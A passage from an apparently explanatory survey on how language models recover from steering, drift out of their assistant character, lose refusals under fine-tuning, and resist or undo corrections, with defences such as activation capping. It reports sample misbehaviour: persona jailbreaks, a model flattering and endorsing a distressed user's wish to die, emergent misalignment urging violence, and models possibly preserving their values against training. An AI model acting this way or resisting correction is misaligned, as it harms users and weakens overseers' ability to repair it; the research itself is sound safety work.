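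The second control asked what keeps the model on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. Once a reply contains some relevant sentences, the model might simply continue in the same vein. McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions for 447 episodes, using a separate relevance score:

| Text written under steering | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| With no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
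| After an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening accounts for 21.7 of the 45.8 points gained, or 47%. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which states what to avoid, or from some internal process that the correction sets off. Selection may also contribute, because an episode counts only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The third row therefore covers only successful recoveries, while the second row includes whatever the model wrote next.

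### Does this count as homeostasis?

Computation in a forward pass runs in one direction, so a later layer can compensate for what an earlier layer wrote but gets no feedback on whether it compensated by the right amount. When a model recovers through generated text, it does get feedback, because it reads what it has written and can try again if a correction fails.

Homeostasis in Cannon's broad sense requires only that some quantity stay within a range, not a sensor or stored target, so the missing loop doesn't rule it out. Near-perfect homeostasis is a fair description of the smallest Pythia model, where the right name's lead stayed nearly constant after the ablation. It doesn't fit the 12B model, which didn't make up for most of the contribution removed, or anti-erasure, which leaves the net contribution at zero. Self-repair in general is better described as partial compensation.

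Restarting works more like a thermostat, but it happens too rarely to regulate the model's behaviour. Some steered replies stayed on topic and needed no correction, but even if a third did, the 70B model would have visibly recovered in fewer than 6% of the rest. The true rate could be higher, because the judge missed replies that returned to the topic without saying so. Llama-3.3-70B is also an old model by now and had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. Models with that training often correct themselves in ordinary use and may resist steering more.

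### When the steering is meant to help

Developers can use steering for safety, for example to make a model more truthful or, through activation capping, to keep it in character. A model that resists an attacker's interference might also resist the developers' steering because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, it has no way to tell the two apart. Self-repair creates a similar problem for anyone who disables a component to remove a bad behaviour, because later layers may restore part of that behaviour.

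Restarts may be a smaller obstacle to safety steering than the opposition between neighbouring layers. They depend on the model reading text that plainly doesn't answer the question, and a reply steered towards honesty would usually still be on topic. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract latents from their tests because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal, and they didn't test safety steering. The opposition between layers can occur without a visible mistake. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that it may explain why effective steering has sometimes required up to ten times a feature's normal maximum. Steering that strongly also risks producing the gibberish that McKenzie and colleagues saw at high strengths.

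## Drift during long conversations and controllers that correct it

A conversation can move a chatbot out of its usual character without anyone editing its weights or activations. This persona drift was easy to spot when Gemma 3 27B grew more frustrated under repeated rejection, because its replies sounded upset. Subtler drift has to be measured, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure it in the residual stream.

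### A direction for the default character

They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built the scale as follows:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work.
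2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. For each role with enough successful replies, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the reply tokens. The result is a role vector.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played role vectors from the average for the default character. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

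A reply's position on this axis is the dot product of its activations with the axis, called its projection. A high projection means the model is close to its default character.

Any two sets of replies have some average difference, so the researchers checked whether this one was meaningful. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors vary most, leaving out the default character. The first of these directions resembled the Assistant Axis in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The default character was almost at one end of this first direction but well inside the range on the next nine. Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the default and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

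The axis is only one possible scale. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play activations, but treats it as a measure rather than as the only location of the assistant character.

### How far conversations move it

To measure drift in three language models, Lu and colleagues paired each of them with three other models that played the user. Each pair held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models being measured stayed within their normal range in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from the default in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

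Low projections followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience felt like, requested a particular author's voice or disclosed emotional distress. Projections stayed high when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions.

One conversation shows how user and model can reinforce each other. A user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher, and Qwen hedged at first. The user kept pushing and mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen's projection had fallen, and it assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality.

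The researchers also tested whether a low projection predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then tried all 440 harmful requests after each opening, one at a time. The further the opening reply was from the default, the more harmful requests the model answered, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The squared correlations imply that this distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

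Much of the remaining variation in harmful answers depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default, but the demon gives more harmful answers. These openings also used explicit role instructions, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about characters that drift gradually.

### Does anything pull the model back?

Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into vectors and used them to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

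The two results fit a model that mostly follows the latest message and carries little over from earlier turns. The change between two replies depends on the previous message as well as the latest one, so the latest message alone should predict it poorly. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is random noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message would then explain only about 10% of the variance in the change, even with nothing pulling the model in either direction.

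In therapy and philosophy conversations, models on average drifted and did not recover while the user kept pressing, whereas a homeostatic model would hold its position or return to it. Models that did recover usually did so after the user changed the request. In one test, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection dropped. Ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually raised the projection again. Qwen had answered every earlier unethical question, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

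The researchers describe this as an "Assistant attractor". The name suggests an internal pull, but the user's ordinary requests could account for the whole effect. A better test would be to send the same neutral message after a long drifting conversation and after a short ordinary one. If the model behaved the same way in both replies, the earlier drift would have had no lasting effect. The regression can't show whether drift persists, because a user's latest message also reflects the earlier conversation.

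Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more directly for a restoring force. They measured context drift, a model's gradual departure from the user's goal, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 on the same conversation. The divergence settled at a roughly constant level instead of growing without limit. They then fitted

change in D = a + bD

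where D is the current divergence. They read a negative b as a restoring force and took −a/b, the level at which the average change is zero, as the equilibrium.

A negative slope can appear without any correction. Suppose D varies randomly around 20, with each turn independent of the last. After a turn at 24, the next averages 20, a change of −4. After a turn at 17, the average change is +3. The slope is −1, even though nothing has responded to the error. The result does count against a random walk, in which every deviation would persist and the total could grow indefinitely.

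A model can also settle far from the target. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated equilibrium was 20.4, a long way from GPT-4.1, though part of that distance exists because they are different models. Reminders of the user's goal at two points in the conversation, an external correction, lowered the equilibrium modestly, to 17.6.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried correcting the activations directly. Activation capping sets a floor under the projection and applies this rule to every token at selected layers:

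h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the projection minus the floor is −3, and the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds three units along the axis and brings the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and the rule changes nothing. In both cases, the rule leaves the part of h perpendicular to the axis unchanged.

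The researchers chose the floor by comparing four percentiles of the projections of 912,000 replies, some in the default character and some in other roles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the default character's average projection falls at about the same point. This is puzzling because the default should score higher than most role-play. They may have counted percentiles from the default end. Either way, a floor close to the default's average will alter many ordinary replies as well as drifting ones.

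Capping a single layer had little useful effect, possibly because later layers often counteract an intervention, as they did in the steering experiments. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The attacks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three uncapped models, so after a 60% cut about 26% to 35% would still succeed. Capping did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings slightly raised some scores. The researchers used these same tests to pick the best of many combinations of layers and floors, so results on new prompts would probably be somewhat worse.

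They then replayed several drifting conversations with the cap on. In one, uncapped Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model treated the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. Reusing the same user messages makes the comparison fair, but a real user would have replied differently to the capped model, starting after its first response.

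### Why capping is a limiter

Capping resembles a mechanical stop that keeps a lever from moving past a certain point. It depends only on the current projection and does nothing when that projection is above the floor. Unlike an integral controller, it keeps no record of past errors.

The difference between a cap and an integral controller matters when later layers undo part of the correction. Suppose the cap brings the projection to 5 at one layer, and later layers reduce it to 4. The cap repeats the same correction at every token, so the shortfall of 1 remains. An integral controller that measured the projection at the last layer would keep increasing its correction until the final value reached 5.

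*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common steering methods amount to proportional control. A constant disturbance therefore leaves a lasting error, as it did in the worked example with a gain of 9. The paper adds an integral term to remove this error and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, to reduce overshoot. However, the error in this method is an average over sets of example prompts, and it accumulates across layers, not across the turns of a conversation.

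*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, is a closer match. It uses an integral term that keeps strengthening the intervention until the accumulated error falls. A chatbot could use the same method across turns, but this would carry a risk that capping avoids. If a user had asked for a pirate story, the controller would treat every sentence of pirate speech as an error and push increasingly hard against it.

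### A controller outside the model

Capping needs access to activations, which companies rarely give to people who use their models through an interface. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller that works through the prompt. A small language model scores each incoming message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and valence v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). Ordinary code then calculates the provocation

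P = I · max(0, −v)

and updates a number called arousal:

arousal ← clip(arousal + gP − d)

The gain g sets how strongly provocation raises arousal, d is a constant decay, and "clip" keeps the result within its limits. Sharma hasn't published the constants, so this example assumes g = 0.3 and d = 0.1. A message with intensity 0.9 and valence −0.8 has a provocation of 0.72 and raises arousal by 0.116. Four such messages in a row raise it from zero to 0.464. A heated but friendly message has no provocation, so arousal falls by 0.1.

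When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, the controller instructs the main model to address the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the sampling temperature if the model allows it. A separate measure of repetition triggers an instruction to try a new angle. For a few turns after an attack, if the user's tone is no longer negative, the controller tells the model that the tension is over.

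The controller receives only numbers, so an attacker can't give it written instructions. The main model still receives the attacker's text and may not follow the controller's advice.

Sharma tested the system on four models with 17 single messages, most of them provocative, and five scripted ten-turn conversations. The same four models rated how reactive each reply was from 1 to 5, giving 16 combinations of model and judge. On the single messages, the controlled version was rated calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations. The difference was statistically significant in 13, and in 11 after correction for multiple tests. Sharma had required in advance that all 16 succeed, so the test narrowly failed.

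| Model | Average fall in reactivity | Judges with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-5.5 was already calm, which left little room for improvement. The 16 results also aren't independent, because four judges scored the same replies from each model.

A larger problem is that single messages can't test a feedback loop, since arousal has no time to build up or decay. The ten-turn conversations can, and the controlled models were calmer there too. Arousal fell steadily in all four models after the simulated attacker apologised, which is the result Sharma emphasises most, but the formula guarantees that fall whenever messages stop being hostile. The replies themselves had little room to become calmer after the apology. Gemini's controlled replies, for instance,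 had already averaged 1.00, the calmest possible score, during the attacks.

A fixed instruction to stay calm might therefore work about as well as the controller. Sharma says comparing the two is the next priority but hasn't done it. A bug during development suggests the comparison could matter. The test software failed to send valence to the controller, so the controller's response to provocation never switched on, but the run still passed. The default instructions, the description of the model's values and the lower temperature were apparently enough.

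No human judged the replies, and the prompts and test messages remain private. Sharma also founded the project. Other people can still rescore the replies using the published transcripts.

Gubernaut measures how the user sounds but does not directly measure how the model is behaving. In the water-bath example, this is like sensing the cold flask but not the temperature of the water. An early version ignored valence and treated heartfelt apologies as further attacks. The present version can miss hostility in a friendly tone, and it registers no provocation from flattery. It might also mistake a user's grief for provocation, if the scoring model gave intense sadness the same negative valence as anger.

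### Feeding a recorded state back

Another outside method gives the model a record of its own earlier state. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) asked models to sort a problem into facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing an action. They then fed that record, including the chosen action, into a second turn and counted how often the decision flipped.

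Across 12 newer models, the record cut the flip rate from 38.5% to 6.9%, and six of them never flipped. Results varied far more among 19 older models, which flipped between 1% and 85% of the time when given their own record. Apparently some models treat an earlier decision as settled, while others work through the problem again.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison, as further tests on the newer models show.

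| How the model organised its answer | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| No set structure | 8.0% |
| Colour, animal, weather, food and mood | 8.2% |
| Meaningless symbols | 11.6% |
| Time, place, participant, activity and object | 41.9% |
| Facts, inferences and emotions, without the record | 38.5% |
| Facts, inferences and emotions, with the record | 6.9% |

With no structure, the models flipped only 8.0% of the time, so the record mostly removed instability that appeared when the models used the structured format without the record.

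Showing a model its previous choice also encourages it to copy that choice. If the first decision was wrong, the mistake becomes the set point for later decisions. Lee and Park do not claim that the decisions improved, and all their scenarios were everyday student dilemmas in Korean.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tests persona drift in long coding sessions and inserts an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI assistant and demonstrates the required format. This raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four new formatting tasks. A placebo with the same structure but no mention of identity did just as well, so the gain does not seem to depend on reminding the model that it is an AI assistant.

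### When a stable loop stays near its target

None of these experiments guarantees how far a model can stray. Control engineers do have a condition that would, called input-to-state stability. A system has it if its distance from the target always satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The first term depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. The second grows with the size of the disturbances. A stable loop with bounded disturbances therefore ends up within a fixed distance of its target, though not necessarily on it.

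For example, suppose a system halves its error at each step and then receives a disturbance of at most 1. Starting from an error of 8, it will be within 2.2 of the target after five steps and within about 2 in the long run. If disturbances can reach 3, the long-run limit rises to 6. If the system instead multiplies its error by 1.1 at each step, the error can grow without limit, however small the disturbances.

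*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this to language models that supervise machines such as robots and power grids. The model chooses settings for a fast conventional controller, and the paper treats any difference between those settings and the ideal ones as a disturbance. If the controller's response to its settings has a Lipschitz constant L, a mistake of size δ changes the command by at most Lδ. If the controller is also stable and the mistake is bounded, the machine would stay near its target. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because both assumptions must be proved for each design.

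The bound on mistakes is the harder of the two. A language model can be confident and completely wrong, so its output probabilities don't measure how large its errors are. A low error rate doesn't provide a bound either, because a model that makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time, has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can limit how often a planner errs, but they assume that future cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker can choose cases that don't.

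Engineers can get around this with a filter that blocks or adjusts unsafe commands before they reach the machine. If a robot arm has a maximum safe speed, the filter can enforce it regardless of the language model's output. Conversations have no agreed quantity that a filter could limit to keep them safe. A controller can easily limit the projection on the Assistant Axis, but keeping it above a chosen value doesn't prove that the next sentence is harmless.

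The other assumption, that the loop is stable, is also doubtful in conversation because the loop includes the user. When Qwen agreed with its user's theory, the user grew more certain and pushed further, and Qwen then agreed more strongly. Such an exchange may amplify small errors, like the system that multiplies its error by 1.1.

### When the character should change

Users want some departures from the default. A novelist may need a bitter narrator, and requests for a distinctive authorial voice were among the messages that lowered projections. Someone in distress may want more warmth than someone asking for a spreadsheet formula. A controller that treats distance from the default as an error will resist these changes too, much as consistency training stopped a model from playing not only Hitler but also Marie Curie.

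A better target for the controller is the behaviour that should stay the same when the model changes voice. A model playing a villain should still refuse to give the user real help with a crime, notice when the user is in danger, and drop the role when asked. Capping may partly allow the voice to change while this behaviour stays stable. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. None of the four benchmarks measured the quality of fiction or role-play, so it is unknown how much capping would hinder a novelist.

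Questions about the model's own nature are harder to classify. Lu and colleagues prefer a nuanced answer about AI consciousness to a flat denial, but they object to the uncapped Qwen's replies for flattering the user's beliefs. Both flattery and serious discussion can produce a low projection, so deciding whether to correct the model requires reading what it said.

The default character may need correcting. If a model usually agrees with its users, a floor set at its typical projection could help preserve that habit. The three models in the study are also small by current standards and ran without step-by-step reasoning. Developers would therefore need to recalculate the axis and the floor for a newer model, and check both again after any further training, which can shift the default character.

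## Whether behaviour survives changes to the weights

A model's refusals, its default character and its ability to correct itself all depend on its weights, and developers often change the weights of a finished model. They fine-tune it on new tasks or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this fragility with a hypothesis they call elasticity. It has two parts:

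- Resistance: a pretrained model is harder to move towards aligned behaviour than to move back.
- Rebound: the more strongly a developer has aligned a model, the faster opposing training undoes the work.

A pretrained model has learned to predict a huge body of text but hasn't yet been trained to be a helpful and safe assistant.

### The way there and the way back

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues compared training in the two directions:

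1. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. Call the copies θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃.
2. Each copy answered a set of new prompts, which gave three sets of answers, D₁, D₂ and D₃.
3. On the forward path, they trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, such as θ₁ on D₃.
4. On the inverse path, they trained the later copy on the earlier one's answers, such as θ₃ on D₁.

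They took a lower training loss to mean an easier path. These are the losses for Llama 3 8B between the first and third copies:

| Fine-tuning data | Forward path | Inverse path |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.259 | 0.234 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.290 | 0.239 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.271 | 0.228 |

The inverse path had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The difference in loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

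That is a consistent result, but it may not measure resistance. The two paths use different answers as targets, and some answers are easier to predict than others. The training loss is the sum of two terms:

loss = randomness of the target answers + KL(target‖model)

Training can reduce only the second term. Suppose θ₁ gives one of two possible answers 90% of the time and θ₂ gives the same answer 70% of the time. When θ₂ learns from θ₁, the loss starts at 0.44 and can't fall below 0.33. When θ₁ learns from θ₂, it starts at 0.76 and can't fall below 0.61. The loss is lower throughout when θ₂ learns from θ₁ because θ₁'s answers are more predictable.

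The later copy has also had more training, which may help it fit any answers of this kind. A better test would subtract the fixed term and count the steps each path takes to match its target. It would also train the later copy towards a third model that is equally far away but not on the route back to pretraining.

The evidence for rebound is stronger because it comes from behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one experiment, safe replies in another), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The higher starting scores could explain the faster decline, but not the lower final scores. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining data.

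### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues attribute elasticity to the sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the code. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by compressing the largest dataset best.

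They consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a tiny new dataset that disturbs the model's fit to both. Under their assumptions, as the new dataset grows,

rate of change in fit to D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change in fit to D₁

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

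The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets together. In practice, a developer fine-tunes on the new data alone, so the pretraining data can influence the result only through what the weights retain. A worse fit to the alignment data also doesn't imply that the model has returned to its pretrained behaviour, since a model can lose its refusals by changing in many ways. Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is another assumption, about how the probability in each dataset is distributed.

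The comparison to a spring can mislead, because a stretched spring returns when released, while a model's weights stay where they are until someone trains the model again. Elasticity is therefore not homeostasis, since nothing in the model acts to reverse the change.

### Misaligned models revert too

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound without referring to pretraining. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest case, where replies are one token long and training on one reply doesn't affect similar ones, a small training step changes S by

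ΔS = η S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

Here η is the step size, aᵢ is the share of aligned replies that take form i, and bᵢ is the share of misaligned replies that do. The drive depends on the new training data. If that data matches what the model already writes, the drive and rebound cancel and S stays the same.

Suppose S is 0.9 and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten forms. If the model always refuses in the same words, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If it uses ten refusals equally often, Σ aᵢ² is 0.1 and the rebound is only −0.08. The formula therefore predicts that narrow alignment training is easier to undo. It also predicts that a mostly misaligned model will tend to revert, because the second term then dominates.

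Results from experiments on small base models matched both predictions. When models had been trained on harmful advice, a few steps of training on benign advice removed most of the misalignment. Models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. But models reverted quickly regardless of how long the first stage of training had lasted, which gives little support to the claim that deeper alignment reverts faster.

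The models also hadn't fully returned to their earlier state. Huang and colleagues stopped the opposing training when a model's safety score matched its original value, then measured the probability it assigned to the safe replies from the first stage. In one run, the typical probability per token was 25% in the original model, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and their reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and their reversal. A pull towards pretraining wouldn't produce this rise. Some of it may come from the opposing training, which used the same kind of prompts, but models with a longer first stage also relearned the old behaviour faster. The same was true when the old behaviour was harmful, so a model that passes its tests after a repair may need only a few steps of bad training to relapse.

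### Choosing which examples to train on

If some training examples do most of the damage, a developer could leave them out. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, find them by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights. For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the loss on every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average.
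2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the batch.

Three models were fine-tuned on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training examples or method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
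|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Separate weight directions for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safest, but it reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points compared with training on those with moderate gradients. Selecting the examples increased computation by 51%. Limiting the size of each gradient without removing any examples hardly helped, so the choice of examples mattered more than the size of the steps.

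Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients trigger elastic reversion. Training on examples with large gradients left two models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones, but the evidence that these gradients point back towards pretraining is weak. In Llama's last MLP layer, their similarity to that direction was 0.104, compared with 0.102 for moderate gradients. Many of the large-gradient examples were questions with very short answers, which an assistant trained to write at length is unlikely to give. Training on them may damage refusals either through elastic reversion or by forcing a sudden change of style.

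### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to suggest violence as a way to make money and to argue for wiping out humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a failure of invariance because training on code should leave answers on other subjects unchanged. It mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

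*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changed the rates of eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. The tests excluded questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). For example, a rise from 60% to 77% is a shift of 0.17/0.40, or 0.425.

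| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the shift. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability. Qwen's near-zero result doesn't prove that it is immune, because the training may have had less effect on it. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, which reached the attention step in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers. They trained each combination only once.

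Many earlier studies used eight questions to detect emergent misalignment. On those questions, the models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18. A model can therefore appear stable when the test doesn't cover the behaviour that changed.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation for the spread, which is that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving on one subject and fits the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

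*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces broad misalignment to a few directions in the activations that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

It is unclear how stable the misaligned state is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in reply length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. With the lengths matched, models could still move back and forth between the aligned and misaligned states. Differences in reply length might also partly explain the fast recovery that Huang and colleagues saw.

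### Pruning, rounding and noise

Pruning and quantisation change a model's weights but are meant to preserve its behaviour. Pruning removes weights to save computation, while quantisation stores them with fewer digits. A simple form of quantisation rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a shared step size, which is the group's largest weight divided by 127 for 8-bit storage, 31 for 6-bit and 7 for 4-bit. If the largest weight is 0.7, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2315, 0.226 or 0.2 respectively.

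These errors matter more for agents than for single answers, because one wrong action affects the steps after it. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to shop online. After 6-bit quantisation, it once chose the right product, colour and size, then kept clicking the size until it ran out of steps, without buying anything.

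Their method, SPrPO, adds noise during reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by rewarding successful attempts. The noise affects the channels in each MLP layer, which are the intermediate numbers that the layer computes. It multiplies each channel by 1 + ξ, where ξ is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = ρ × m / √s

Here ρ sets the overall amount of noise, m estimates how much the agent is improving, and s measures how sensitive the reward is to that channel. A channel with four times the sensitivity gets half the noise. The agent attempts its tasks with this noise, and training updates the weights with the same noise in place. One more pass over the same attempts then estimates the sensitivities for the next round.

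Wang and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Change after training | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, SPrPO | WebShop, ordinary | WebShop, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 91.9 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 65.0 | 75.9 | 18.7 | 30.1 |
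| 20% of channels removed | 41.7 | 47.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| 6-bit weights | 87.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 47.8 | 48.1 | 9.6 | 8.2 |

SPrPO also protected the agent against kinds of damage that weren't used in training. Its largest gains, about 17 percentage points, came after the researchers removed 70% of the individual MLP weights on ALFWorld or 15% of the channels on WebShop. With noise like that used in training, the largest gain was about 12 points. Part of SPrPO's lead comes from a higher original score rather than greater stability. With 6-bit weights on ALFWorld, both agents kept about 99% of their original score. On WebShop, stability did improve, with the share kept rising from 79% to 93%. At 4 bits there was little or no gain, and on ALFWorld an alternative that trained against worst-case noise did better, at 59.6%.

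Each training step took 67% longer on ALFWorld and 78% longer on WebShop, though the finished agent needs no extra compute to run. The amount of noise, ρ, also needs careful tuning. On WebShop, halving ρ removed nearly all the benefit, and raising it by 50% cut the undamaged agent's success rate to 48%.

### Stability against correction

An agent can safely ignore rounding errors in its weights because they carry no information about how it should behave. Fine-tuning is different because developers use it to repair faults. A model that resists harmful fine-tuning may also resist these repairs.

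Bach and colleagues' filter could block needed corrections. Suppose a medical chatbot is confidently wrong about a dose and gives the right one a probability of 1%. The loss on the correct answer is 4.6, compared with 0.1 for an answer it already gives 90% of the time. The filter would probably discard the correction as an outlier. A developer who used the filter for routine updates would have to turn it off to correct the dose.

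Varied training data has a similar drawback. Huang and colleagues recommend it because it makes aligned behaviour harder to undo, but their formula also applies to misaligned behaviour, so a model that misbehaves in many ways should be harder to repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, and that editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition. Other repairs only hide the fault. Domingues and colleagues cite models that passed standard tests after treatment but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled their training data. Consistency training can also entrench a fault, and there is some evidence that models can act to preserve their values during training.

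Ideally, a model's weights would resist harmful changes and accept good ones, but nothing in a gradient identifies which kind of change it will make. A company that hosts its own model can decide who may fine-tune it and on what data, so it can keep the model easy to correct. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can train them, so any protection has to be built into the weights, which may also make the model harder to fix.

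## Agents whose goal is to keep quantities within a range

Some researchers propose building stability into an agent's goal by giving the agent set points to stay near instead of a quantity to maximise. Suppose an agent looks after someone who needs 5 units of food and 5 of drink. It could score an outcome by adding the two amounts together, or by squaring each amount's distance from its target and adding the squares.

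| Food, drink | Sum (higher is better) | Squared deviation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 20, 0 | 20 | 250 |

If the score is the sum, 10 units of food and no drink score the same as 5 of each, and 20 units of food score higher than both. Using squared deviations instead gives the balanced outcome the best score.

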